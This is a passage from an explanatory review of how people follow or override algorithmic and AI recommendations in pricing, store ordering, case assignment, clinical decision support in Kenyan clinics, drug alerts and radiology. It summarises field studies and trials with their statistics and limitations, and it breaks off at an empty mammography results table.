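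Even so, the simulation shows how a manager can have better information than the software and still get worse results. According to the estimates, the managers could get much more information about the best price than the algorithm had, but they rarely found the time. In the accuracy model, this corresponds to a low *u*, because advice has no effect in cases the manager never considers. Garcia and colleagues also find that delegation would be a mistake when managers have enough information and can change prices with little effort.

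### Zara's price cuts and revenue feedback

Zara's managers had the opposite problem from the hotel managers and changed prices too readily. In the winter sale of 2010, the software's median recommended price cut was zero, while the managers' median cut was about 20%. A typical override cut a price that the software had recommended leaving unchanged.

Before the software arrived, managers' rule of thumb was to cut the price of a group of products if it would not sell out by the end of the sale at its current rate. They also cut prices to merge two groups, which left them with fewer decisions because the company did not allow merged groups to split again. The software was instead designed to maximize revenue, even if some clothes remained unsold.

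Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that managers still relied on the old rule after the new tool was introduced. For each additional week that a group of products would take to sell out, managers were about one percentage point more likely to override the recommendation. The screen may have encouraged this because it displayed stock and the speed of sales as prominently as the old reports had, and unsold clothes are easier to picture than lost revenue.

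A heavier workload had different effects in the two kinds of country. For each additional price to set within a product group, managers of Zara's own stores became 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the software, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. When busy, managers of Zara's own stores seem to have fallen back on their old rule, while franchise managers seem to have left more of the work to the software. The evidence for the franchises is weaker.

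These overrides probably cost Zara money, because the software had raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a 2008 pilot in two countries. The company expected managers to follow the recommendations voluntarily, especially as their pay rose with revenue. When they did not, Zara changed the screen twice instead of making the recommendations compulsory.

In 2011, the screen began to show clearance revenue as a share of the initial stock's full-price value. This had no significant effect on adherence. In 2012, Zara added the same manager's figure for that week of the previous year, so that managers could tell whether a number was good or bad. Adherence at the franchises then rose by about 9.5 points relative to the company's own stores.

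This comparison is weaker than a randomised experiment because every country received the new screen at the same time. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca therefore used the own-store countries as a comparison group, but managers there had helped to design the changes and could have responded to them too. If they did, the estimate would be too low. It would be too high if franchise managers were catching up for other reasons, such as growing familiarity with the tool.

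Adherence rose most, by 15 points, among the franchise managers who had followed the software least, and fell by 5 points among those who had followed it most. Some of this pattern could be chance, because people with unusually low or high scores tend to score closer to the average next time. After both changes, average adherence was still below 70%. Revenue performance also improved between 2010 and 2013, but there was no comparison group to show how much of the improvement was due to the new screen.

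### Deployment and other differences between the firms

At both Zalando and the hotels, most prices stayed at whatever the default was. This fits the idea that people avoid effort and tend to accept defaults. Zara's weekly routine may also help explain why its managers acted more. They had to consider prices for the whole country every week, so they had already put in much of the effort that kept hotel managers from looking.

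But the default can't explain the whole contrast, because the firms differ in too many other ways. A Zalando manager may be responsible for so many products that most prices would go unexamined whatever the default. A hotel manager has guests and staff to look after, whereas Zara's country managers had a pricing committee to support them. Zara's sales also had a fixed end date, which gave managers an obvious reason to worry about leftover stock.

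Pay and ownership did not ensure that managers followed recommendations. Zara's software was designed to increase revenue, and its managers earned more when revenue rose, yet they rejected a large share of the recommendations. The hotels also stood to gain from better prices, but their managers left most recommendations unused. Financial incentives may matter more when they conflict with the software's aim, but neither case provides a test of that.

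Even within Zara, the gap of almost 15 points between own stores and franchises has several possible causes. Managers of the company's own stores had to use the tool but could override it, whereas franchise managers could ignore it. The first group also worked together at headquarters in Spain, where they could see how colleagues used the software, while the franchise managers worked for separate companies.

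Zalando's experiments avoid these problems because they compare similar products within one firm. But they changed whether an override could take effect and kept the default the same. To isolate the effect of the default, a firm would have to randomly assign products to two groups, with the algorithm's price taking effect automatically in one and waiting for approval in the other. It would also need to track profit until the season's stock had sold.

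### Ordering stock and filling vending machines

*Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025) compares stores that received order recommendations from software with other stores in the same chain. The recommendations, based on a simple moving average of past sales, improved service levels (how reliably a shop can meet demand from stock) by 2.9% without requiring more stock. Managers also spent 36.5% less time on ordering each day, which gives them a reason to keep using the system even though sales and revenue did not change significantly.

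Managers in these stores often ordered popular items earlier than the software recommended, or in larger quantities. In interviews, they said they expected rises in demand that the software had not yet detected. They tended to postpone orders for slow-selling items because they worried about having too much stock. Li and colleagues conclude that even a basic algorithm can work well if managers are free to adjust it.

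*The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, an abstract of a talk about another field experiment on store orders, reports that managers were least likely to follow the recommendations when the algorithm was most precise. People may trust their own judgement when demand is steady and want help when it is erratic, but erratic demand is also harder for the algorithm to forecast. In the accuracy model, this would mean that managers reject advice in the cases where it is most often right.

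Employees can keep overriding such a system for years after a firm installs it. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examined a European supermarket chain that had used its software for more than three years. An employee in each store had to confirm or adjust every order the software proposed for a group of products. Employees accepted 79% of about 11,300 proposals for packaged meat and ready meals unchanged and adjusted the rest.

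The employees' mistakes were partly predictable. They reduced 21% of orders for products that had recently run out, compared with 15% for products that had not. They probably treated sales as if they were demand. Suppose a shop sells out of ready meals by early afternoon after selling ten, although customers would have bought 16. The software estimates the missing sales and proposes 16, but the employee remembers that the shop sold ten and cuts the order, so the shop may run out again the next day.

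In a simulation with data from two other stores, blocking reductions after a recent shortage led to fewer shortages at little extra inventory cost. Like Zalando's filter, this rule lets employees keep their discretion except where their overrides tend to do harm. Pay is unlikely to have caused the error, because the employees received a fixed salary and a bonus based on the store's profit, so they gained nothing from empty shelves.

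In other stores, managers overrode the software partly because it left out the cost of handling goods in the store. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* covered 19,417 combinations of product and store in five supermarkets, where managers consistently changed the timing of the proposed orders. Blocking these changes would have made the orders look more accurate but made the stores harder to run.

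Recommendations can also fail because the workers who have to carry them out may not do so. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi tested an algorithm that chose which drinks to stock in vending machines around Tokyo, updating its choices for every machine each week based on sales. Simulations suggested that it would increase revenue. According to a summary by HKUST, Kawaguchi's university in Hong Kong, revenue did not increase in the field, because workers on average did not follow the algorithm.

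Kawaguchi also included the workers' own sales forecasts in the algorithm, which made them slightly more likely to follow it. Permission to adjust an algorithm had a much larger effect in the student forecasting experiments, but those students only had to type a number. A vending-machine worker has to load different drinks to follow the advice, and the usual selection stays in the machine if they ignore it. Workers were more likely to follow the algorithm when sales were stable and when they had less discretion in their job. Including their forecasts helped more where sales were volatile and workers had more experience and discretion, which suggests that the best way to deploy an algorithm depends on who uses it.

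### Assigning cases in Peru

Peru's environmental enforcement agency tried something closer to full automation. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment with 95 of the agency's legal analysts and 1,405 cases against companies suspected of breaking environmental rules. Managers had traditionally assigned cases to analysts, and the agency must drop any case that misses its legal deadline. The agency hoped that an algorithm would spread the work more evenly and keep cases from expiring.

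The algorithm accounted for each case's complexity and deadline, and for how much work an analyst could do. The researchers randomly assigned 56 analysts to receive its lists and 39 to receive cases from their managers, with both sets of cases drawn from the same pool. Managers could not revise the algorithm's lists, so the experiment compared replacing their judgement with leaving it in place.

By the end of 2023, analysts had finished about 40% of cases overall, and they were about 5 percentage points less likely to finish a case under the algorithm. The evidence for this difference is moderate, because it was statistically significant only at the 10% level and a test that repeatedly reshuffled the analysts between groups gave *p* = 0.07. The researchers found no clear change in fines or appeals, but they could observe these outcomes only for cases that had progressed far enough.

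The likely cause was a loss of information about who was good at what. When managers assigned the work, experienced analysts were 15 points more likely than others to receive a complex case. With the algorithm, the difference was only 3 points and could have been due to chance. The drop in timely completion was concentrated in complex cases, although this result too was significant only at the 10% level. The effect did not depend on how unevenly managers distributed the work, so there is little support for the idea that fairer workloads would raise output.

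Circumstances favoured the managers over the algorithm. The agency was hiring dozens of temporary staff, and when it ran the algorithm, it had not yet hired 34 of the 104 analysts it planned to use, so the software could not match cases to their skills. The managers had fewer analysts to assign than usual, because the algorithm handled the rest, and may have chosen more carefully.

The same experiment also showed analysts suggested completion dates for a random selection of cases, which they were free to ignore. These dates raised timely completion by about 4 points, again with only moderate statistical support. Among cases handled by the same analyst, the gain was about 5 points when a manager had assigned the work and close to zero when the algorithm had. This difference could easily be due to chance, so it is too early to conclude that suggested dates work only when a manager assigns the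 work.

The dates may also not have increased the total amount of work done, since analysts could finish the dated cases sooner by leaving others until later. When managers assigned the work, analysts with more dated cases completed more overall, but the managers may have given those cases to more productive people.

Ferreira and Cermeño León caution that a system in which managers can override algorithmic recommendations might perform differently. In Peru, for example, the algorithm could have flagged cases close to their deadline while managers moved the complex ones to experienced analysts.

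## On-demand advice, background checks and alerts in clinics

The hotel managers missed useful price recommendations because they rarely found time to look at them. A clinician who has to ask for advice can miss it for the same reason, or because the case looks easy. In February 2024, Penda Health, a private company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, introduced AI Consult, a tool that gave clinicians advice from a large language model when they pressed a button. In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that checks every visit automatically in the background.

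Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship, and diagnoses and prescribes independently. In 2019 and 2020, Penda had already added rule-based reminders for some common conditions to its electronic records. Adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, though other quality work at the time probably contributed. The rules covered too few conditions to help with the variety of patients a clinical officer sees in a day.

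### The button version

To get advice, a clinician pressed a button in the patient's record and chose a kind of feedback, such as a short summary or a treatment plan. The software sent the record to the model without the patient's identity and displayed the reply, which the clinician could ignore. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, analysed 258,106 visits from February to September 2024 and found that use rose from 4% of visits to 47%. Penda had supported the launch with repeated training and help from colleagues, so the button alone does not explain the growth.

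Obong'o and colleagues also held interviews and focus groups with 42 staff. Some clinicians used the tool for many tasks, while others saved it for complex or unclear cases and skipped it when they felt confident. Obong'o and colleagues concluded that overconfident clinicians are prone to underuse on-demand advice and recommended that developers look for alternatives.

The interviews show that clinicians chose when to ask for advice, and a clinician may be right that a common cold needs no second opinion. However, the researchers did not check whether the visits without advice contained avoidable errors, so it is unclear how well clinicians chose.

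*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher figure for use of the button version, "about 60%" of visits. The difference probably comes from which visits and months each figure covers. The 47% is a share of all visits, including those for dental care, laboratory tests or medicines, in which staff seldom used the tool. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers only clinical consultations. Clinicians used the tool in 46.8% of these from July to September 2024, but use was still rising, and by September it exceeded 60% in seven of the 16 clinics. Use that month ranged from about 41% to 81% across the clinics.

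A rough calculation supports this explanation. Clinicians made 20,085 requests in September. At the eight-month average of 1.35 requests per visit, that is about 14,900 visits. This equals 46% of an average month's visits of all kinds (about 32,300), but 57% of an average month's clinical consultations in that quarter (about 26,100). So "about 60%" is plausible for consultations at the end of the period, and 47% is plausible for all visits.

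### What clinicians did with the advice they requested

Clinicians often changed nothing after asking for advice. In their safety study, Agweyu and colleagues had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 consultations in which a clinician had requested the longest kind of feedback, and in 62% of them the clinician made no change in response. The reviewers found a safety concern in the initial notes of 547 consultations, and the tool helped clinicians reduce the risk in 118 of these (22%).

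The reviewers also judged that the tool had given potentially harmful advice in 115 consultations (7.8%). Clinicians fully or partly adopted that advice in 67 of these consultations (58%). Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice, which would be a serious failure in how clinicians reviewed the tool's advice.

The comparison probably exaggerates the problem. When Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the 37 cases that reviewers marked as major safety concerns, most involved omissions in the advice, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician could "follow" that advice by leaving the notes alone, whereas following good advice usually meant changing a plan. The difference between 58% and 22% may therefore partly reflect the effort of making a change, and it doesn't show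 that clinicians preferred bad advice.

Clinicians also chose which consultations to ask about, and the study had no comparison group without the tool. So the study cannot show whether the button version reduced errors overall.

### How the background version decides when to interrupt

Background checking can catch a problem that a clinician had no reason to ask about. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold until she saw a yellow alert about his raised heart rate, with advice to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri said she would have sent the child home without the alert.

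The background version runs whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field and moves to another part of the record. The fields cover the patient's complaint, the clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. The model receives everything entered so far and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- Green means no concerns, and a tick appears.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, and a bell appears that the clinician can open or ignore.
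- Red means a safety-critical concern, and a pop-up appears that the clinician has to view and acknowledge before continuing.

A red alert therefore adds mandatory review to background checking, but once clinicians have acknowledged the message, they can leave the diagnosis or prescription unchanged.

Penda had difficulty deciding when to run the check. It first considered checking only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Checking too early also caused problems, because the model would comment on unfinished notes. In one early design, acknowledging a red alert counted as leaving a field, which set off another check on notes the clinician was still writing. Clinicians could get stuck in a loop of irrelevant pop-ups until engineers removed this trigger.

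Penda set the threshold for each colour mainly by giving the model written instructions and examples. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, produced a red alert because clinicians need them for almost any diagnosis. At first, incomplete medical histories also produced red alerts. These alerts were reasonable, but avoiding them would have required much longer histories than Penda's clinicians normally took, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It also added the green tick after finding that clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

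Speed influenced Penda's choice of GPT-4o, which Agweyu and colleagues say the button version had also used. Penda valued fast answers over the extra ability of slower reasoning models, because advice that arrives after a decision is hard to act on. Responses still slowed when many clinicians used the tool at once, and Penda had to rewrite the software to bring the average response time below three seconds.

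### The weak first month and the coaching that followed

Penda tested the background version in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. It randomly assigned half of the clinicians in each clinic to use the tool. For the others, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording its results without showing them to the clinician. This let Penda see which alerts the comparison group would have received and whether those clinicians fixed the problems unprompted.

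Penda's main measure was the share of visits "left in red", meaning the last check of at least one part of the record was red. If a clinician fixed the problem, the next check would normally be yellow or green. At the start, clinicians with the tool left 35% to 40% of visits in red, about the same as clinicians without it. Over the first month, their rate was only slightly lower.

Penda reviewed the red alerts and found most of them sound, so it looked for other explanations. Some alerts arrived late or did not appear reliably. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect medicines. In one case from this period, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the software produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Investigators could not tell whether the clinician had seen them.

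From March, managers and respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool, discussed real cases where an alert had helped, and coached clinicians individually. They asked clinicians to write notes during the visit so that advice would arrive in time. Penda also told each clinician their own left-in-red rate and which tenth of their peers they fell into, and praised those who did well. Many clinicians were surprised by how they compared. Zara had also changed what its managers could see about their own results, but it compared those results with their past ones rather than with their colleagues'.

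By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool left about 20% of visits in red, compared with 40% for those without it. The 10% of clinicians with the lowest rates went from 20% or less to zero. The overall average doesn't show that clinicians with the highest rates got worse again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had disengaged from the tool.

Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which any part of the record was red on its first check also fell, from 45% to 35%. It stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid problems before the software flagged them. They found the same pattern in first checks of treatment. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that would pass the software's checks, for example by always recording vital signs, though recording vital signs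 can itself improve care.

If nearly half of ordinary visits produced a red result, as in shadow mode, a clinician who pressed the button only in difficult cases would probably have missed many alerts. It is less certain how many of those alerts mattered, since a red result could mean a dangerous prescription or an incomplete note.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the two groups in their tables total 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians used the patients' notes to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with the tool, with 95% confidence intervals.

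| Type of error | First month | Following seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5% to 27.3%) | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7% to 23.6%) | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

The main results, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, come from the period with coaching. Korom and colleagues take the weaker results in the first month as evidence that coaching matters. The improvement coincided with coaching, but the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, and Penda was making the software faster and more reliable at about the same time. To separate these causes, Penda would have had to coach only some of the clinicians who had the tool.

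The percentages are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that clinicians without it made a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits and a treatment error in about 57%. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* warns that these high error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the apparent benefit.

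The raters also disagreed quite often. Two physicians judging whether a visit contained an error had an agreement score between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They saw only the written record, so a fuller note could make the same care look better. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. When language models rated the notes instead, GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. One possible reason is that clinicians had adapted their notes to what a language model checks for.

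Visits were longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it, and the gap was largest in visits with many checks. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients treated by clinicians with the tool reported that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

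The physicians found a treatment error in 33.6% of the visits in which the last treatment check was green, compared with 68.1% of those in which it was red. The colours did not distinguish good from bad choices of tests. A clinician who stopped checking after seeing green would risk the omission errors that Skitka and colleagues found in simulated flights. Penda's study did not test whether this happened, but clinicians with the tool made fewer errors overall, so any such effect was smaller than the benefit.

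### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

In a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether the background version benefited patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in all 16 clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnoses and death.

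Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the raw difference. The two groups were spread differently across clinics, with one clinic accounting for 23% of patients with the tool and 9% of those without it.

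Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial around a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could detect only a large effect. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The result makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

The trial gives stronger evidence that the tool improved clinicians' recorded decisions. Six Kenyan family physicians rated 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating with the tool were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. However, the tool did not clearly improve specific practices such as antibiotic use in patients with fever or the treatment of high blood pressure. Visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time in the earlier study may not be inevitable.

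The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered 71.6% of these responses unjustified, so many of the partial responses must have been unjustified too. These figures cover only visits with a red alert, whereas the left-in-red rate is a share of all visits.

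Penda added no incentives for using the tool during the trial, so the results are closer to ordinary practice. But the company already had regular audits and feedback, and the trial began four days after the earlier study ended. Some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used the background version shortly before, and if they had learned from it, that would have reduced the difference between the groups. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Agweyu and colleagues disclose that two of them hold stock options in Penda and that OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice.

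### What changed besides the button

No study randomly assigned clinicians to the button or the background version. The increase from 47% of visits to every visit follows from the design. Comparing how many errors each version prevented per 1,000 visits would be more informative, but the button version had no comparison group from which to calculate its number.

The background version differed in more than how it was deployed. Its new instructions included summaries of clinical guidelines and details of Penda's clinics. It gave short, colour-coded messages instead of longer replies, and it came with coaching and peer comparison. Clinicians also had almost a year's experience with AI advice by then. Any of these differences could have made them more willing to act on the advice.

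Still, both the on-demand and background versions could run on GPT-4o, so the improvement did not depend on a more capable model. In the first month of the background version, clinicians no longer had to ask for advice, but they still left almost as many problems unresolved as those without the tool. Getting them to respond to the automatic checks took further work. To separate the effect of the checks from the effect of that work, Penda could give some clinicians a button and others automatic checks, with the same instructions, messages and coaching for both.

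Penda intends to keep the tool. Its chief medical officer, Robert Korom, told TIME that the company probably wouldn't want its clinicians to be "completely without this". It is less certain that clinicians will keep responding to it. Njeri found the advice helpful only about half the time. The two studies of the background version each lasted less than three months, and experience with older drug alerts suggests that attention can decline after that point.

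### Override rates for drug alerts

Hospitals have used rule-based drug alerts for decades, and doctors override most of them. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier override rates of 49% to 94%. The study covers a hospital in Seoul that had tried to avoid alert fatigue by displaying warnings in the order line instead of in pop-ups, so doctors could carry on without responding. From July 2016 to December 2017, the system displayed about 2.7 million alerts to 993 doctors, who overrode 61.9% of them.

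Overrides began to rise more quickly after about 12 months, so a three-month trial would have missed the change. On average, a doctor's override rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first 12. The rise was larger among doctors who received more alerts, which is consistent with alert fatigue. However, the number of alerts also rose after the first year, and the supplier updated the rules every month, so the alerts may have become less useful.

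A high override rate can reflect irrelevant alerts rather than careless doctors. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewed 382 alerts from the same hospital's emergency department. Doctors overrode 92.9% of them, and only 28 (7.3%) were appropriate for the patient. The reviewers judged the doctors' response to be right in 92.4% of cases, usually because the doctor had ignored an irrelevant warning. The proportion of appropriate alerts was unusually low partly because the sample came from the 20 drugs whose alerts doctors overrode most often.

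Only 28 of the alerts were appropriate, and doctors wrongly overrode 15 of them. The sample is small, but it illustrates why the overall override rate is a poor measure of safety. A hospital could lower the rate by removing irrelevant alerts, even if doctors continued to override just as many important ones.

Computer logs can also make doctors look more compliant than they are. Park and colleagues selected 182 of the alerts because the log showed that the doctor had changed or cancelled the order. The patients' records showed that many of these doctors had prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours. At least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were really overrides. The earlier override figure of 61.9% may be too low because it came from logs, although the hospital changed its supplier of drug rules in the meantime.

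AI Consult's red alerts appear far more relevant than these drug alerts. The Seoul reviewers blamed rules that ignored the patient's condition, whereas a language model can take the whole note into account. However, one Penda clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even when the notes said the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. The comparison is also loose, because the Kenyan physicians rated whether advice was safe and appropriate and did not pick the alerts that clinicians most often ignored.

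### Pop-ups, passive alerts and hard stops

An *interruptive alert* stops the user's work until they respond, as a pop-up does. A *passive alert* appears on the screen, but the user can ignore it. Passive alerts are less annoying, but users may not see them.

In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* (2019), Blecker, Pandya and colleagues tested two versions of an alert with 12 hospital clinicians in New York. Both versions recommended a common heart-failure drug. One popped up when the clinician began to order tests, and the other was a link in a sidebar. Every participant tried both, in random order.

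Seven of the 12 participants did not quickly notice the sidebar link, and the experimenters had to point it out. Participants readily noticed the pop-up, but many found it got in the way, and some said they would dismiss it without paying attention. Preferences depended on people's jobs. A senior trainee who reviewed every patient's checklist at the end of the day liked the sidebar, while a first-year trainee who was busy placing orders thought a pop-up would be a useful reminder.

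The experiment was too small and artificial to show which version would change more prescriptions. Blecker and colleagues note that the few studies comparing uptake of the two kinds have not consistently favoured pop-ups. Some participants suggested combining them, with a sidebar link that turns into a pop-up if nobody has dealt with it by the end of the day. AI Consult also combines the two, but uses the bell or the pop-up depending on how severe the problem is.

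A *hard stop* blocks the order rather than just showing a pop-up, as in the Shanghai hospital's mandatory tier. It prevents a tired doctor from clicking past a warning about a dangerous order, but it also blocks a doctor who has a good reason to go ahead.

Strom and colleagues (2010) tested this trade-off in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals either to work as usual or to face a nearly complete block when they ordered the two drugs together. They counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

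By that measure, the block worked well. Clinicians responded as intended to 57.2% of alerts in the group with the block, compared with 13.5% of the equivalent orders in the other group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The group with the block had 194 alerts, or about one delay for every 50 alerts.

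The ten-minute measure could not distinguish a prevented injury from a delayed treatment, because in both cases the clinician did not reorder the drug. The trial also did not establish how many cases of bleeding the block prevented, so it cannot show whether the harm outweighed the benefit. It does show that adherence can rise simply because a system makes disagreement difficult. A hospital that uses hard stops needs a fast way to approve exceptions, and it needs to follow up the patients whose orders the software blocked.

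## Medical imaging AI in routine use

The doctors in Seoul overrode more drug alerts over time. In contrast, radiologists at a large US health system who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs rejected far fewer of its findings in the second year than in the first. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked 117,063 scans and the 389 radiologists who interpreted them between 2012 and 2024. The health system's eight sites introduced the AI at different times from August 2019 to July 2022.

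### Blood clots in the lungs

A pulmonary embolism is a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. To find one, a radiologist has to search hundreds of cross-sectional images from a single scan. The AI examines each scan as it enters the radiologists' queue. If it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top and shows an orange alert with the key image and a heat map of the suspicious area. Otherwise, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey mark. This setup combines background checking with a mild form of routing by risk, because the AI changes the order of the work but a radiologist still reads every scan.

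The change in reading order probably made little difference. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan, so the AI worked mainly as a second opinion during the reading. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis was 3.6 hours before the AI was introduced and 3.7 hours afterwards.

The AI flagged about 11% of scans. On average, radiologists agreed with it on 84% of the scans it flagged and 97% of those it did not. They rejected about 30% of flagged clots in the first year and 12% in the second, and the rate then levelled off. Throughout, they found clots in 2% to 3% of unflagged scans.

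Radiologists may have rejected fewer flags because they learned from patients' later results that the AI was usually right. They may also have begun to check its findings less carefully, which would be automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that worries about liability could also have reduced rejections, since a radiologist who dismisses a correct flag has missed a clot despite a warning.

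The data fit all of these explanations because they contain the AI's answer and the radiologist's answer but no independent diagnosis. An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose that 85 of every 100 flagged scans really show a clot and 15 are false alarms:

| | False alarms rejected (of 15) | Real clots rejected (of 85) | Total rejected | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 13 | 17 | 30 | 81 |
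| Second year, if radiologists learned | 12 | 0 | 12 | 97 |
| Second year, if they checked less | 4 | 8 | 12 | 81 |

Rejections fall from 30 to 12 in both second-year scenarios. If radiologists learned, they accept nearly all the real clots and still reject most false alarms. If they checked less, they are no more accurate than before and accept 11 false alarms instead of two, so more patients receive blood thinners they don't need.

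The hospital could separate the two by asking specialists to re-read a random sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI's answer or the original report. The sample would have to include flags that radiologists accepted, because automation bias would appear there. It should also include unflagged scans, in case radiologists had started to miss clots when they saw a grey mark. Experiments with deliberately wrong advice could also test this, but only on old scans, so that no patient is at risk.

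Repeat scans offer a little evidence about whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Among 26 patients scanned again within 30 days after a radiologist rejected the AI's flag, the radiologist and the AI agreed on the second scan that 65.4% had no clot and 30.8% had one. The sample is small, doctors chose whom to scan again, and a clot can form or dissolve between scans.

### Attention to the alerts

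Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also measured how often each radiologist moved the mouse over the AI's alert before signing the report. They divided 153 radiologists into four groups:

| Average share of alerts the radiologist hovered over | Agreement when the AI flagged a clot |
|---|---|
| 8.3% | 80.9% |
| 17.8% | 87.7% |
| 26.3% | 90.9% |
| 44.5% | 80.8% |

They suggest that the least engaged radiologists bypassed the alerts and relied on their own judgement, while the most engaged examined the AI's evidence and found reasons to reject it. They describe moderate engagement as a possible "sweet spot". But the group that agreed with the AI most was not necessarily the most accurate, and could equally have accepted the most false alarms. Radiologists could also have examined the evidence because they already doubted the flag. Hovering is a rough measure of attention, since a radiologist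 can study the original images without touching the preview.

Even after five years, radiologists differed widely in how often they rejected the AI's flags. Some rejected about half, while the median radiologist rejected almost none. Part of this spread must be chance, because many radiologists rarely saw a flag. The 44 with the lowest volume read 300 scans between them, of which only about 32 would have been flagged at the average rate. Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0%, but rejection was not clearly related to experience.

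The average number of these scans per radiologist rose from 5.3 to 10.4 a month after the AI arrived. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues see this as a possible productivity gain, but note that changes in staffing and demand could also explain it. Deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients, an increase more than five times its standard error, though the researchers describe mortality as roughly unchanged. The AI may not have caused this increase, because the later period included the COVID-19 pandemic and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%. A before-and-after comparison therefore can't show whether the AI helped or harmed patients. The researchers plan to estimate the AI's effects using its staggered introduction and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists.

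### An AI score that sets the number of readers

Researchers can test breast screening more thoroughly by waiting to count the cancers it missed. Many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to screening with AI.

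In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

The detection rates in the first row of the table come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, and the other rows come from Gommers and colleagues. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening, or within two years of the last screening.

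| Outcome | Screening with AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
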